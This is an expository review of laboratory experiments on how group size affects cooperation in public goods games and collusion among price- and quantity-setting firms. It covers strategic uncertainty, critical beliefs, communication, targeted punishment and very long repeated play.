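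| Group size | Minimum discount factor, MPCR fixed at 0.75 | Minimum discount factor, total return fixed at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

In very large groups, the middle column approaches 0 and the last column approaches 0.67. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found the same limit of 0 in a more general model that holds the level of the public good fixed, and concluded that cooperation is feasible even in a large market. In Wang and Zudenkova's model, where members are sometimes unable to contribute, the incentive to cooperate first rises with group size and then falls, so cooperation should be easiest in groups of intermediate size.

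Most of the contribution experiments held the marginal per capita return (MPCR) fixed across group sizes, so based on incentives alone, larger groups should have cooperated more. They usually did at an MPCR of 0.3. But at 0.75, the Nottingham groups of eight contributed much less than pairs, even though the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation was one seventh as high for the groups of eight.

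A discount factor well above the minimum needed to sustain cooperation doesn't guarantee full cooperation. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) had 15 fixed groups of four play with a marginal per capita return of 0.5 and a continuation probability of 5/6. With $1 tokens, a player who keeps one while the others contribute earns $2.50 instead of $2.00, but loses $1 in every later round if the others respond by never contributing again (grim trigger). Cooperation can therefore be sustained with a discount factor of at least 0.33, and the continuation probability put it at 0.83. The groups still gave only about half their tokens at the start and stayed near that level in most rounds.

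### One bad apple

Larger groups are more likely to include a defector, even if people are just as cooperative in them. If 80 per cent of people cooperate and they join groups at random, 64 per cent of pairs will contain no defector (0.8 × 0.8), compared with only 41 per cent of groups of four and 17 per cent of groups of eight.

The harm one defector does depends on the game. In a Bertrand market, one seller who undercuts takes all the buyers at once. In a public goods group of eight, one free rider lowers the average contribution that each of the others sees by only a seventh, so the damage builds up over several rounds.

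A small calculation shows how this could make larger groups decline faster. Suppose that 20 per cent of people never give. Everyone else gives all their tokens in the first round, and in each later round gives the average of what the other group members gave in the round before. The table shows giving as a share of all tokens, averaged over every possible mix of players.

| Round | Pairs | Groups of four | Groups of eight |
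|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 64% | 55% | 53% |
| 5 | 64% | 47% | 39% |
| 10 | 64% | 42% | 25% |

In pairs, a cooperator matched with a free rider stops giving after one round, while two cooperators matched with each other keep giving everything. Most groups of eight contain a free rider and several cooperators, and the cooperators lower one another's giving a little further each round. The decline depends on group size even though groups of every size have the same kind of players, who start with the same choices.

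This pattern closely resembles the Nottingham results at an MPCR of 0.75, where contributions started at a similar level in all group sizes and generally fell faster in the larger ones. It doesn't fit the results at an MPCR of 0.3, where groups of eight contributed more than groups of four. The calculation leaves out the number of people who benefit from a contribution, so it can never predict more cooperation in a larger group.

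Larger groups also make it harder to respond to a free rider. A player who stops giving in a pair hurts only the free rider, but in a group of eight the same response also hurts six others, who may be cooperating and who now see one more player not giving. Seeing who gave what, as the Nottingham players could, doesn't help if the only available response hurts everyone else in the group.

### How confident a cooperator has to be

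A player who foresees all this may decide not to cooperate at all. Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed a way to measure that risk in pairs, and *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) extended it to larger groups. In this approach, a player must choose between grim trigger and defecting in every round without knowing which the others will choose, a doubt economists call strategic uncertainty. Both strategies can be equilibria, so theory doesn't settle which one to choose. The critical belief is how likely each other player must be to cooperate for the two strategies to have the same expected payoff.

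In their game, each player either cooperates or defects, and benefits from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperate. To keep the formula simple, we scale payoffs so that each player earns 1 per round if everyone cooperates and 0 if everyone defects. Whatever the others do, a player earns x less by cooperating than by defecting, so a lone defector earns 1 + x, and a cooperator earns −x if anyone else defects.

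A player who picks grim trigger gives up x in the first round, whatever the others do. If all n − 1 others have also picked it, the player earns 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ). If even one has not, everyone defects from the second round on and the sacrifice brings nothing. When each of the others cooperates with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is p^(n−1). The two strategies pay the same if

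x = p^(n−1) × δ/(1 − δ),

which gives a critical belief of

p = ((1 − δ)x/δ)^(1/(n−1)).

With δ = 3/4 and x = 1, the expression in the large brackets is 1/3, so cooperating is worthwhile if the chance that all the other players cooperate is at least 1/3. In a pair, the other player has to be at least 33 per cent likely to cooperate. In a group of four, each of the three others has to be at least 69 per cent likely to do so, and in a group of ten, each of the nine others has to be at least 89 per cent likely.

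When p is 1, the same condition gives the minimum discount factor, x/(1 + x), which doesn't depend on group size. At x = 1, the minimum is 0.5 for any number of players. Changing the group size in this game therefore changes the risk of trying to start cooperation, but not the temptation to leave a group that is already cooperating.

When the critical belief is below one half, cooperating is the better choice for a player who thinks each other player is as likely to cooperate as not. In the two-player experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, cooperation was low when the critical belief was above one half, and rose as the critical belief fell further below one half.

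### Critical beliefs in a price-setting market

The same reasoning helps explain why groups of four sellers in Fonseca and Normann's Bertrand experiments failed to keep prices up, even though they easily met the minimum discount factor for collusion.

Suppose each seller either asks 100 or undercuts at 99, and that everyone charges the competitive price once anybody has undercut. Let H be the expected number of rounds, counting the present one. A seller who asks 100 earns a share 1/n of the market in every round if all the others do the same, and otherwise earns nothing. On average, this is worth p^(n−1) × H/n of one round's market profit. A seller who asks 99 gets the whole market once, or splits it with any others who also ask 99, which is worth (1 + p + … + p^(n−1))/n on average. Ignoring the one-unit difference in price, asking 100 is at least as good if

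H ≥ 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^(n−1).

If p is 1, the right-hand side equals n, the number of rounds that the minimum discount factor requires. If a seller has any doubt about the others, the right-hand side is larger than n, and each additional seller adds a larger term than the previous one.

Fonseca and Normann's participants could expect about 25 rounds at the start and 6 rounds once a die roll decided whether the game continued. The table gives the critical belief at both points.

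| Sellers | At the start | Once a die roll decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.76 | Cooperation never pays |

The confidence a seller needs in each rival before trying the high price rises most between two sellers and four, which is also where prices fell in the experiment. A seller with one rival should try the high price even if that rival is very unlikely to go along with it, but a seller with three rivals must be ten times as confident that each will.

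Still, 0.40 is not a very demanding figure, yet prices in groups of four fell almost to zero within five rounds. Part of the reason may be that the calculation oversimplifies cooperation by assuming that cooperating sellers all know to ask 100. The sellers had 101 prices to choose from and no way to agree on one, so a seller who asked 60 in good faith would still undercut anyone who asked more. This is more likely to happen with three rivals than with fewer.

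### Groups of two, four and ten

Boczoń and colleagues tested their model with 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Each student earned $20 in a round if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. In the high-cost version, cooperating cost $9, so x was 1. A lone defector earned $29, and a cooperator earned $2 if anyone else defected. In the low-cost version, cooperating cost $1, and these payoffs were $21 and $10.

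Every student played 20 supergames, all with the same cost and group size. Groups were redrawn for each supergame, and after each round there was a 3/4 probability of another. Players learned only whether all the others had cooperated in that round, so when cooperation failed in a group of ten, a player couldn't tell whether one or all nine of the others had defected.

The researchers chose the group sizes so that a lower cost would exactly offset the effect of a larger group. The critical belief is 0.33 for both pairs at the high cost and groups of four at the low cost. It is 0.69 for both groups of four at the high cost and groups of ten at the low cost.

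These figures assume that players judge each of the others separately. A player might instead reason that people are much alike, so either all the others will cooperate or none will. Extra players then add no risk, so the critical belief depends only on the cost. It would be 0.33 at the high cost and 0.04 at the low cost.

The table shows results from the last five supergames, when the students knew the game well.

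| Cost of cooperating | Players | Critical belief | First-round cooperation | Later-round cooperation | Later rounds in which all the others cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 2 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| $9 | 4 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| $1 | 4 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% | 29.3% |
| $1 | 10 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% | 0% |

Increasing group size from two players to four reduced first-round cooperation by 47 percentage points at the high cost, and increasing it from four to ten reduced it by 44 points at the low cost. The minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation was the same for every group size (0.5 at the high cost and 0.1 at the low cost), so a stronger temptation to defect can't explain either drop.

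The drops also count against the idea that players treat the others as all alike. Boczoń and colleagues tested how common that belief was by fitting a mixture of the two kinds of belief to the data. The best fit put a weight of 9 per cent on "all or none" for first-round choices and 3 per cent for later ones, both small but statistically different from zero. They inferred these weights from the students' choices, not from stated beliefs, so the estimates are reliable only if the rest of the model is. A few people who cooperate regardless of the others, which is easier to do at $1 than at $9, would produce a similar pattern.

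In a version where high-cost groups of four could chat before playing, nearly everyone cooperated in the first round, which is more direct evidence that doubt plays a role.

### Changing the group size halfway through

Each treatment had different students with different experiences, so Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size within a session. After ten supergames at the high cost, they unexpectedly switched some pairs to groups of four and some groups of four to pairs.

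The students who moved from groups of four to pairs immediately cooperated more. Their first-round cooperation rose from 18 per cent in their last supergame in fours to 60 per cent in their first in pairs, and it was still 58 per cent at the end. Those who moved from pairs to groups of four kept cooperating at first, but their cooperation gradually fell to 17 per cent by the last supergame.

Whether the same people cooperated depended on how many others they faced. Cooperation declined slowly in the new groups of four, which suggests that students who had done well in pairs stayed somewhat optimistic until they had failed several times. The experiment also shows that people can cooperate in small groups even after a bad history in larger ones.

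### Where the critical belief goes wrong

First-round choices don't fit the model well. Conditions with the same critical belief should have produced the same level of cooperation, but groups of four at the low cost started 29 points above pairs at the high cost, and groups of ten at the low cost started 32 points above groups of four at the high cost. The low cost encouraged people to try cooperating more than the model predicts.

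The predictions fit later rounds better. Using the earlier two-player experiments, Boczoń and colleagues predicted 37 per cent cooperation in later rounds at a critical belief of 0.33, and 16 per cent at 0.69. Three of the four conditions came reasonably close, but cooperation was practically zero in the high-cost groups of four, where all four members cooperated in only one of 1,145 rounds. The researchers point to the $9 loss and the constant bad news.

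The assumption that players use grim trigger also looks doubtful in the groups of ten. If players stopped cooperating for good after one failure, cooperation should have vanished after the first round, because the chance of all ten cooperating when each does so 36 per cent of the time is about 1 in 30,000. Yet 18.5 per cent of later choices were cooperative, in groups that never succeeded in those supergames. Some people keep trying when another attempt costs only $1. Sellers in Fonseca and Normann's larger markets similarly asked for high prices after the market had collapsed.

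Another test changed the requirement for success in a high-cost game with four players, so that only two had to cooperate for the whole group to benefit. This should make success easier, but it leaves players unsure who will cooperate and who will free-ride. According to the model, this extra uncertainty is so great that defecting is the better choice whatever a player believes about the others.

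Groups of four that needed only two cooperators succeeded in 25.5 per cent of rounds, compared with 36.0 per cent for ordinary pairs. As the model predicted, loosening the requirement didn't make four players as successful as two. But the model also predicts more cooperation in ordinary groups of four, which need all four players to cooperate, and these never succeeded in the supergames compared. Feedback may explain the difference. If a quarter of players cooperate, a group that needs all four succeeds in only 0.4 per cent of rounds, so its members soon learn that cooperating almost never works, while a group that needs only two succeeds often enough that some members keep trying.

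### Two to nine players with the same key payoffs

In the Pittsburgh game, much as in a Bertrand market, one defector wipes out the whole benefit. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, used a less severe game, in which each player's earnings depend on the share of the others who cooperate. In the basic version, everyone earns 14 if all cooperate and 10 if all defect. A lone defector earns 18, and a lone cooperator earns 6. These four payoffs are the same for groups of two, three, four, six and nine, so the minimum discount factor is 0.5 at every size.

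In this game, a single defector reduces each cooperator's earnings far less in a larger group. In a group of two, a cooperator earns 6 instead of 14 if the other player defects. In a group of nine with one defector, each cooperator earns 13.

The experiment ran in continuous time, so players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked. They saw the current share of cooperators on the screen. Each supergame ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. The 72 students in the main version played 21 supergames each, moving between group sizes and three sets of payoffs.

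Averaged over the three sets, the share of time players spent cooperating fell steadily from 57.2 per cent in pairs to 13.2 per cent in groups of nine. Full cooperation fell more abruptly, taking up a substantial part of the time in pairs and groups of three but little or none in groups of four or more. In these larger groups, everyone was already defecting about 40 per cent of the time in the first half minute, and nearly all cooperation was gone within a minute.

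Smaller groups also learned to cooperate. Between the first seven supergames and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three. It didn't rise in groups of four or more, although the same students played in groups of every size. Groups of three typically lost cooperation early in a supergame and then recovered it, eventually reaching the level of the pairs.

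Experience in the larger groups apparently had little effect on how people played in pairs. An earlier continuous-time experiment by Maria Bigoni and colleagues, which used only pairs and one of the same sets of payoffs, found 67 per cent cooperation, compared with 66 per cent here. Whether a student's previous group had been smaller also made no significant difference.

The other two sets of payoffs made cooperation harder. Lowering a lone cooperator's earnings from 6 to 2 reduced cooperation by 9 points on average, and raising a lone defector's from 18 to 22 reduced it by 12. Group size had a weaker effect under both, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when a lone defector earned 22, probably because cooperation was already low in small groups and had less room to fall.

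Martínez-Martínez and Normann held the temptation to defect constant and attribute the effect of group size to strategic uncertainty. Cooperation was lower in larger groups from the first choice, by about 4 points for each extra member, so players seem to have expected less cooperation in them before they saw how others played. The researchers report similar results with several ways of calculating the standard errors, but the main weakness remains that the 72 students took part in only three sessions, within which everyone repeatedly met everyone else.

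The model correctly predicts that cooperation is harder in larger groups, but it greatly underestimates the effect, because the critical beliefs are much too low to predict that these groups would fail. In the basic version, Martínez-Martínez and Normann calculate critical beliefs of 0.002 for pairs, 0.12 for groups of four and 0.45 for groups of nine. Subjects in Pittsburgh cooperated a good deal at a critical belief of 0.33, yet here cooperation collapsed in groups of four at 0.12.

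The calculation may fit the results poorly in part because it assumes unrealistically fast reactions. It treats a tenth of a second as one round, so a cooperator risks only that much time's losses before reacting to a defector. People react more slowly, and they may wait to see whether the others start cooperating. If a player risks five seconds of losses instead, the critical belief rises to about 0.09 in pairs, 0.44 in groups of four and 0.74 in groups of nine. These figures fit the results much better.

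### Quantity-setting markets with equal incentives

Nobuyuki Hanaki and Aidas Masiliūnas came to a different conclusion in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*. They ran ordinary quantity-setting markets with two and four firms, and normalized ones with two, three and four. A firm's price depends on its rivals' total output in an ordinary market and on their average output in a normalized one. In a normalized market with four firms, each rival affects the price as much as it would in an ordinary market, while in one with two firms, the single rival affects it three times as much. Normalizing makes the equilibrium, the collusive output and the profit from defecting the same for every number of firms.

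In the experiment, 360 participants played 20 rounds in fixed groups. On the scale in the last column, 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 100 is full collusion.

| Market | Firms | Minimum discount factor | Output relative to equilibrium | Collusion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.53 | 1.02 | −10 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 0.61 | 1.30 | −80 |
| Normalized | 2 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 5 |
| Normalized | 3 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 2 |
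| Normalized | 4 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the ordinary markets, four firms were much more competitive than two, but in the normalized markets the number of firms made no significant difference to output or profit. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the usual effect of adding firms in quantity-setting markets comes from changes in incentives or in which choices stand out, rather than from the difficulty of coordinating more people.

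The minimum discount factor seems too similar in the two ordinary markets to explain such a large gap. Hanaki and Masiliūnas offer a more convincing explanation based on mistakes. Firms could choose any output from 0 to 50, and the equilibrium output per firm was about 27 in pairs and 16 in groups of four. Someone choosing at random would produce 25 on average, which is slightly below the equilibrium in a pair but 56 per cent above it in a group of four. Confusion alone would therefore make larger markets look more competitive.

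Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) found that two firms collude tacitly more easily than four or six in ordinary markets, but their result does not show how much of the difference comes from the number of firms itself.

The finding of no effect in the normalized markets is fairly precise. Four firms were an estimated 5 points less collusive than two, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 15 points less to about 5 points more. This excludes anything like the 40-point fall in Horstmann's price-setting markets. But normalized pairs scored only 5, so there was almost no collusion for extra firms to reduce.

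Firms in normalized pairs chose outputs close to the collusive level in 5.8 of the 20 rounds, compared with 4.1 in groups of three and 3.0 in groups of four. Firms in pairs also chose very competitive outputs more often, and the two tendencies roughly cancelled out in the averages.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas think this reflects feedback more than collusion. The average output of three rivals varies less than the output of one, so a firm in a pair more often sees an extreme figure, and the best reply to it is also extreme. The spread of choices was similar at the start and grew over time, as this explanation implies. It would also have grown if some pairs had learned to collude while others competed fiercely, which the researchers don't rule out.

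### Reconciling the results

Hanaki and Masiliūnas suggest that the effect of group size depends on whether a player's earnings are tied to the lowest choice in the group, the total or the average. When the lowest choice matters, as in a Bertrand market, each extra player adds another chance that someone will choose low. With an average, extreme choices tend to cancel out. This explanation fits the steep drop in cooperation in Boczoń and colleagues' game, where one defector was enough for failure, but not the large group-size effect in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's game, which uses an average.

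The number of options may matter more than group size. In a second version of their experiment, with 70 other students, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let players choose any level of cooperation between none and full. Players cooperated significantly less than with two options, and markedly less even in groups of two and three, although the researchers had thought the change might help cautious groups build up cooperation gradually. The effect of each extra player shrank from about 5 points to about 1, and under the basic payoffs group size no longer had a significant effect. Hanaki and Masiliūnas found similar results with 17 possible outputs.

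Public goods games provide some support for this. *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) found somewhat more cooperation when players had two choices than when they had the usual ten, according to Martínez-Martínez and Normann. A player's intentions are obvious with only two choices, but a middling choice among many could be a half-hearted attempt to cooperate or a mild defection, and others may treat it as a defection to be safe.

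A wide choice can't be the whole explanation, though, because Horstmann's pairs could choose from many prices and still came close to the monopoly price. They had 60 rounds to do so, three times as many as Hanaki and Masiliūnas's firms.

Experience probably contributed as well. The pairs in Düsseldorf became much more cooperative over 21 supergames, and the gap between small and large groups widened as they did. Hanaki and Masiliūnas measured a single supergame, so their pairs could not start again with a new partner after a bad beginning. Their game also had a fixed length, so in theory the firms had no collusive equilibrium to coordinate on. Strategic uncertainty can make large groups less cooperative than small ones only if the small groups have a realistic chance of cooperating. In the normalized markets, even pairs earned almost exactly the one-shot equilibrium profit.

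## Communication, punishment and longer play

Experimenters have changed the rules of these games to test three explanations for why larger groups fail to cooperate. If they fail because their members doubt one another, anything that reduces the doubt should help, even when the payoffs stay the same. If they fail because nobody can respond to a defector without also hurting everyone else, a penalty aimed only at the defector should help. If people in larger groups just take longer to learn to cooperate, more rounds should be enough.

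### Talk that binds nobody

In standard theory, a seller who promises to ask 100 gains as much from asking 99 as a seller who made no promise. Fonseca and Normann point out that repeated games therefore often have the same equilibria whether or not players can talk. But talking may help players settle on one of them.

Boczoń and colleagues tested the effect of communication in the high-cost game for four players, where cooperation had almost disappeared. Groups played ten supergames without communicating. Before each of the next ten, members could send one another any messages they liked. In the last five supergames, 98.8 per cent of players cooperated in the first round and 80.6 per cent in later rounds, compared with 3.5 and 0.6 per cent in groups that never communicated.

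The researchers then ran the same treatment with a continuation probability of 1/2 instead of 3/4. A player who cooperates gives up $9 in the first round and gains $9 in each later round if everyone else also cooperates. At 3/4, a supergame lasts an average of three rounds after the first, so cooperating can be worthwhile even for a player who has some doubt that the others will cooperate. At 1/2, it lasts an average of one round after the first, so even a player who is certain that all three others will cooperate can expect only to break even.

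Chat helped much less in the shorter games. First-round cooperation was 30.0 per cent, but later cooperation was only 4.4 per cent, and players saw all three others cooperate in just 0.2 per cent of later rounds. Chat seems to remove doubt about the others, which is enough only when a player without that doubt would gain by cooperating. If it worked mainly by making people kinder, it should have helped more in these games. Boczoń and colleagues can't say exactly how chat removes doubt. Messages may show that the others understand the game, or make strangers feel less distant and easier to trust.

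### A minute of chat between sellers

Fonseca and Normann tested communication in the simple Bertrand game. Groups played 29 rounds without communicating, then another 24 with a minute of anonymous typed chat before each round. Everyone in the market saw every message. The table leaves out the first five rounds of play.

| Sellers | Average selling price, silent | Average selling price, chat | Gain | Rounds with chat that sold at 99 or 100 |
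|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 75% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 77% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 53% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 36% |

Prices rose in all 24 markets once sellers could chat, and groups of eight did slightly better with chat than pairs had done without it. Sellers usually proposed a price of 100 immediately, and in 14 markets everyone charged it in the first round with chat. Pairs without chat never sold at 100 in the rounds counted, so chat helped partly by letting sellers agree on a price.

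Groups of four gained the most from talking. Fonseca and Normann think this could explain why studies of real cartels find no simple link between the number of firms and the chance of a cartel. Firms that talk about prices risk a fine, so they have the most reason to talk where it adds most to their profits. Two firms may already do well without it.

The evidence that medium-sized markets gain most is weaker than it appears from the averages. Pairs started at 50, so they could gain at most another 50. The difference in gains between pairs and groups of four was not quite significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.055), and the gains of groups of six and eight did not differ significantly from those of pairs. In the last five rounds, groups of four and six gained almost the same amount (57 and 56).

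Larger groups still had lower prices when they could talk, apparently because they had more sellers who might defect, not because each seller was less reliable. When a market was at 100, the chance that it would leave that price in the next round was 8 per cent in pairs, 5 per cent in groups of four, 15 per cent in groups of six and 22 per cent in groups of eight. If sellers decided independently, the chance that any one seller would leave was between 1 and 4 per cent in every group size, and slightly lower in groups of eight than in pairs.

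Larger markets also recovered less often. As in the silent markets, raising the price works only if every seller does it. A market whose price had fallen below 99 returned to 100 in the next round 19 per cent of the time with two sellers, 9 per cent with four, 4 per cent with six and 1 per cent with eight.

One market of eight shows how this can happen. Its sellers held the price at 100 for 12 rounds, until one asked 99. Another seller threatened a price war, the offender apologized, and they all agreed to return to 100. Two sellers undercut in the next round and a third in the round after that. Each time, some sellers wanted to retaliate, but others argued that "we all get more in the end if we stick to 100". Two of them finally carried out the threat and asked 0, but the agreement never recovered, and the price averaged 38 over the last seven rounds.

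Chat also helped sellers avoid price wars. The market price fell from 100 to 99 in 21 cases, and in ten of them it stayed at 99 or above in the next round. Sellers apologized, or let the one they had cheated take the next round's profit. A few markets agreed from the start to take turns, with one seller asking 99 and the rest 100. None of these sellers broke the arrangement.

### When the talking stops

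Fonseca and Normann reversed the order for another six markets of four sellers, allowing chat first and then removing it. Prices averaged 89.0 with chat and 67.0 after it ended. Groups of four that had never chatted averaged 6.0, and practice without chat didn't help them.

This is perhaps the strongest evidence in the experiment that larger groups have trouble starting to cooperate, rather than lacking the incentive to continue. Both sets of sellers faced the same payoffs when they could not chat, but one set already knew which price to ask and had seen the others ask it. Prices still tended to fall once the chat ended, and outcomes varied so much between markets that even this large difference had a p-value of 0.055.

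Fonseca and Normann cite a similar result from Isaac and Walker's public goods experiment, in which people met face to face. Contributions rose when participants could talk and stayed high after the experimenters stopped the discussions.

### Chat between firms that choose quantities

Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison in ordinary quantity-setting markets. Their 180 participants played 24 rounds in fixed groups of two, four or six, with or without chat. The scores below are based on average output, where 0 is the one-shot equilibrium and 100 is full collusion.

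| Firms | Score, silent | Score, chat | Perfect collusion, silent | Perfect collusion, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 99 | 23% | 63% |
| 4 | 8 | 105 | 0% | 67% |
| 6 | −14 | 87 | 0% | 49% |

(A score above 100 means that firms produced slightly less than the most profitable amount. The last two columns give the share of rounds in which every firm came within about one unit of that amount.)

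Once firms could talk, their number had no significant effect on collusion, so talk added more to the market's total profit as the number of firms rose, with no peak at four. With only six markets of six firms in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate decline in collusion. Still, the result clearly differs from that of the price-setting experiment, where large groups colluded much less than pairs even with chat.

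Much of the difference is probably due to how much a firm loses when a rival it trusted defects. Suppose four quantity-setting firms each produce 12 units, close to the collusive amount, and each earns 612. If one then raises its output to its most profitable level, the others still earn 378 each. In the Bertrand game, one seller who undercuts leaves the others with nothing. Fonseca and colleagues make the same point, and add that quantity-setting firms face a harder calculation. Price-setting firms have an obvious target of 100, but quantity-setting firms have to work out together that the target is 12 units. The number 12 was the most frequent term in the four-firm chats and never appeared in the pairs' chats.

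The kind of communication matters too. According to Fonseca and colleagues, Joseph Harrington and coauthors found in 2016 that open conversation brought prices close to the monopoly level in markets with two and three sellers. Non-binding price announcements had a moderate effect, and only in markets with two sellers. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) compared verifiable information about firms' past actions with non-binding statements about their future ones. The verifiable information raised prices only slightly. A seller with several rivals seems to need some assurance about what they will do next, and their past prices provide little of it.

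Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments found that communication raised cooperation more in larger groups, as we would expect if people in larger groups have more doubt about what the others will do and communication reduces it. Balliet acknowledged, however, that the studies included too few large groups for a thorough test.

### Punishing one player instead of the whole group

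The eight sellers whose agreement failed knew who had undercut them, but talking gave them no way to punish only the defectors. As in a public goods group, any retaliation would also hurt the loyal members. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) explain in *Institutional authority and collusion* that this applies whether firms retaliate by cutting prices or by producing more.

In *Collusion among many firms*, Roux and Thöni (2015) let quantity-setting firms punish particular rivals in markets of two, four, six and eight firms. Without targeted punishment, firms colluded more in smaller markets, as is usual. Targeted punishment increased collusion in markets of every size, and beyond two firms its effect grew with the number of competitors. Roux and Thöni suggest that it may even reverse the usual pattern, making collusion easier with more firms.

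This fits the idea that larger groups suffer when members cannot direct their response at the defector alone. But a defector in a market of eight also faces seven possible punishers, rather than three in a market of four. If each can impose the same loss, the larger group can threaten a larger total penalty, which could explain some of the increase.

### Paying to punish in groups of 4 and 40

Targeted punishment is more familiar from public goods games. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 and 2002 that people in groups of four gave much more when they could see what each member had given and pay to reduce that member's earnings. In theory, the option to punish shouldn't matter in a single game, since a player who cares only about money would never pay to use it.

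Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2011), in *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, tested whether punishment works in groups of 40. Their 560 students in Hangzhou stayed in the same groups for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and half the groups had punishment first. Each token spent on punishment cost the target three. The software changed players' labels every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

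Groups of four had an MPCR of 0.4. Some groups of 40 had the same MPCR, while others had an MPCR of 0.04, which kept the total return from a token at 1.6, as in the groups of four. The table averages results across the two orders of play. "Low givers" are roughly the bottom quarter of contributors in a round.

| Group size | MPCR | Giving, no punishment | Giving, punishment | Tokens each member spent on punishment | Low givers punished |
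|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 35% | 62% | 8.3 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 48% | 76% | 29.6 | 73% |
| 40 | 0.04 | 12% | 29% | 9.1 | 41% |

At an MPCR of 0.4, punishment raised contributions by 27 percentage points in both groups of four and groups of 40, but members of the larger groups spent more than three times as much on it. In groups of 40 with an MPCR of 0.04, members spent about as much on punishment as those in groups of four, and contributions rose less. By the last round, punishment was raising contributions by 10.6 of the 20 tokens in groups of four, 9.2 in groups of 40 with the higher MPCR, and 3.2 in those with the lower MPCR. Over all ten rounds, the increase was significantly smaller in the low-MPCR groups only when the rounds without punishment came first.

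Xu and colleagues attribute the waste in larger groups to poor coordination. Suppose a quarter of the members give little, and each of the others buys one punishment point. In a group of four, the single low giver receives three points. In a group of 40, thirty people punish ten low givers, so the average is still three points, but nobody knows whom the others are punishing. If each picks a target at random, about 41 per cent of the low givers will receive fewer than three points and 4 per cent will receive none, while others will receive more than it takes to change their behavior.

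Coordination can't be the only reason punishment worked less well at an MPCR of 0.04. A player gains 0.96 by keeping a token there, compared with 0.6 at an MPCR of 0.4, so the same fine is a weaker deterrent. Most members also gave very little, so similar spending on punishment was spread over more people.

Punishment increased giving but did not always leave people better off. In the groups of four, it led each member to give an extra 54 tokens over ten rounds, which added about 32 tokens to the average member's earnings, but the fines and the cost of imposing them took away about 33. In the groups of 40 at the lower MPCR, the gain was about 21 and the cost 36. Only the groups of 40 at the higher MPCR clearly benefited, because each extra token there returned 16 to the group. These groups gave more than the groups of four even without punishment, so punishment was not reversing a collapse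 caused by group size.

### Twelve hundred rounds

Most of the experiments so far lasted between 10 and 60 rounds. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, fitted 1,200 rounds of a quantity-setting game into less than two hours by making each round four seconds long. Their 72 participants played in markets of two or three firms and changed partners every 400 rounds. They didn't know how profits depended on output, but after each round they saw every firm's output and profit.

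Competition was fierce at first because participants copied the most successful firm. All firms sold at the same price, so the firm that produced the most earned the most, as long as the price was above cost. Copying therefore pushed output up toward the level where no firm made a profit. After about 50 rounds, output began to fall, and in pairs it fell below the one-shot equilibrium without levelling off there.

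Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also called *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with six pairs and six groups of four. They used a more standard demand function and kept the same firms together for all 1,200 rounds, which should have made collusion easier. The table shows average output in both experiments on the same 0-to-100 scale.

| Experiment | Firms | Rounds 1–400 | Rounds 401–800 | Rounds 801–1,200 |
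|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 50 | 57 |
| Friedman and colleagues | 3 | −5 | 3 | 26 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 2 | −21 | 42 | 45 |
| Oechssler and colleagues | 4 | −78 | −40 | −33 |

Markets varied widely around these averages. In the last 400 rounds of the original experiment, median output in pairs was almost fully collusive, so a minority of competitive pairs pulled the average down. In Heidelberg, three pairs sustained the most profitable output and the other three settled near the equilibrium.

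Friedman and colleagues say their groups of three reached deep into collusive territory. That seems generous, since the groups got only about a quarter of the way from the equilibrium to full collusion, although one group colluded perfectly in the last block. Collusion was still increasing when the experiment ended, so a longer experiment might have produced more of it.

None of the groups of four became permanently collusive. One came close around round 800 but later returned to the equilibrium, and three never reached even the equilibrium. Output in these groups stopped falling after about 600 rounds, which makes it harder to argue that they only needed more time. Still, the sample is six markets, and the comparison between three and four firms relies on experiments with different demand functions and matching.

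The extra rounds may have helped pairs most because of what participants learned. Friedman and colleagues found that participants gradually stopped copying the most profitable firm and moved toward the average output of the others. This works much like returning a partner's last move, because when one firm raises or cuts its output, the others soon do the same. Participants did this without working out the game. In a paid quiz afterward, none of the 12 people asked in each treatment realized that producing more than the equilibrium amount would lower their profit when the others kept to it.

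With three firms, though, matching also hurts the firm that did nothing wrong, and all three have to come back down together. In the last 400 rounds, pairs that lost collusion spent an average of 14 rounds without it, while groups of three spent 90.

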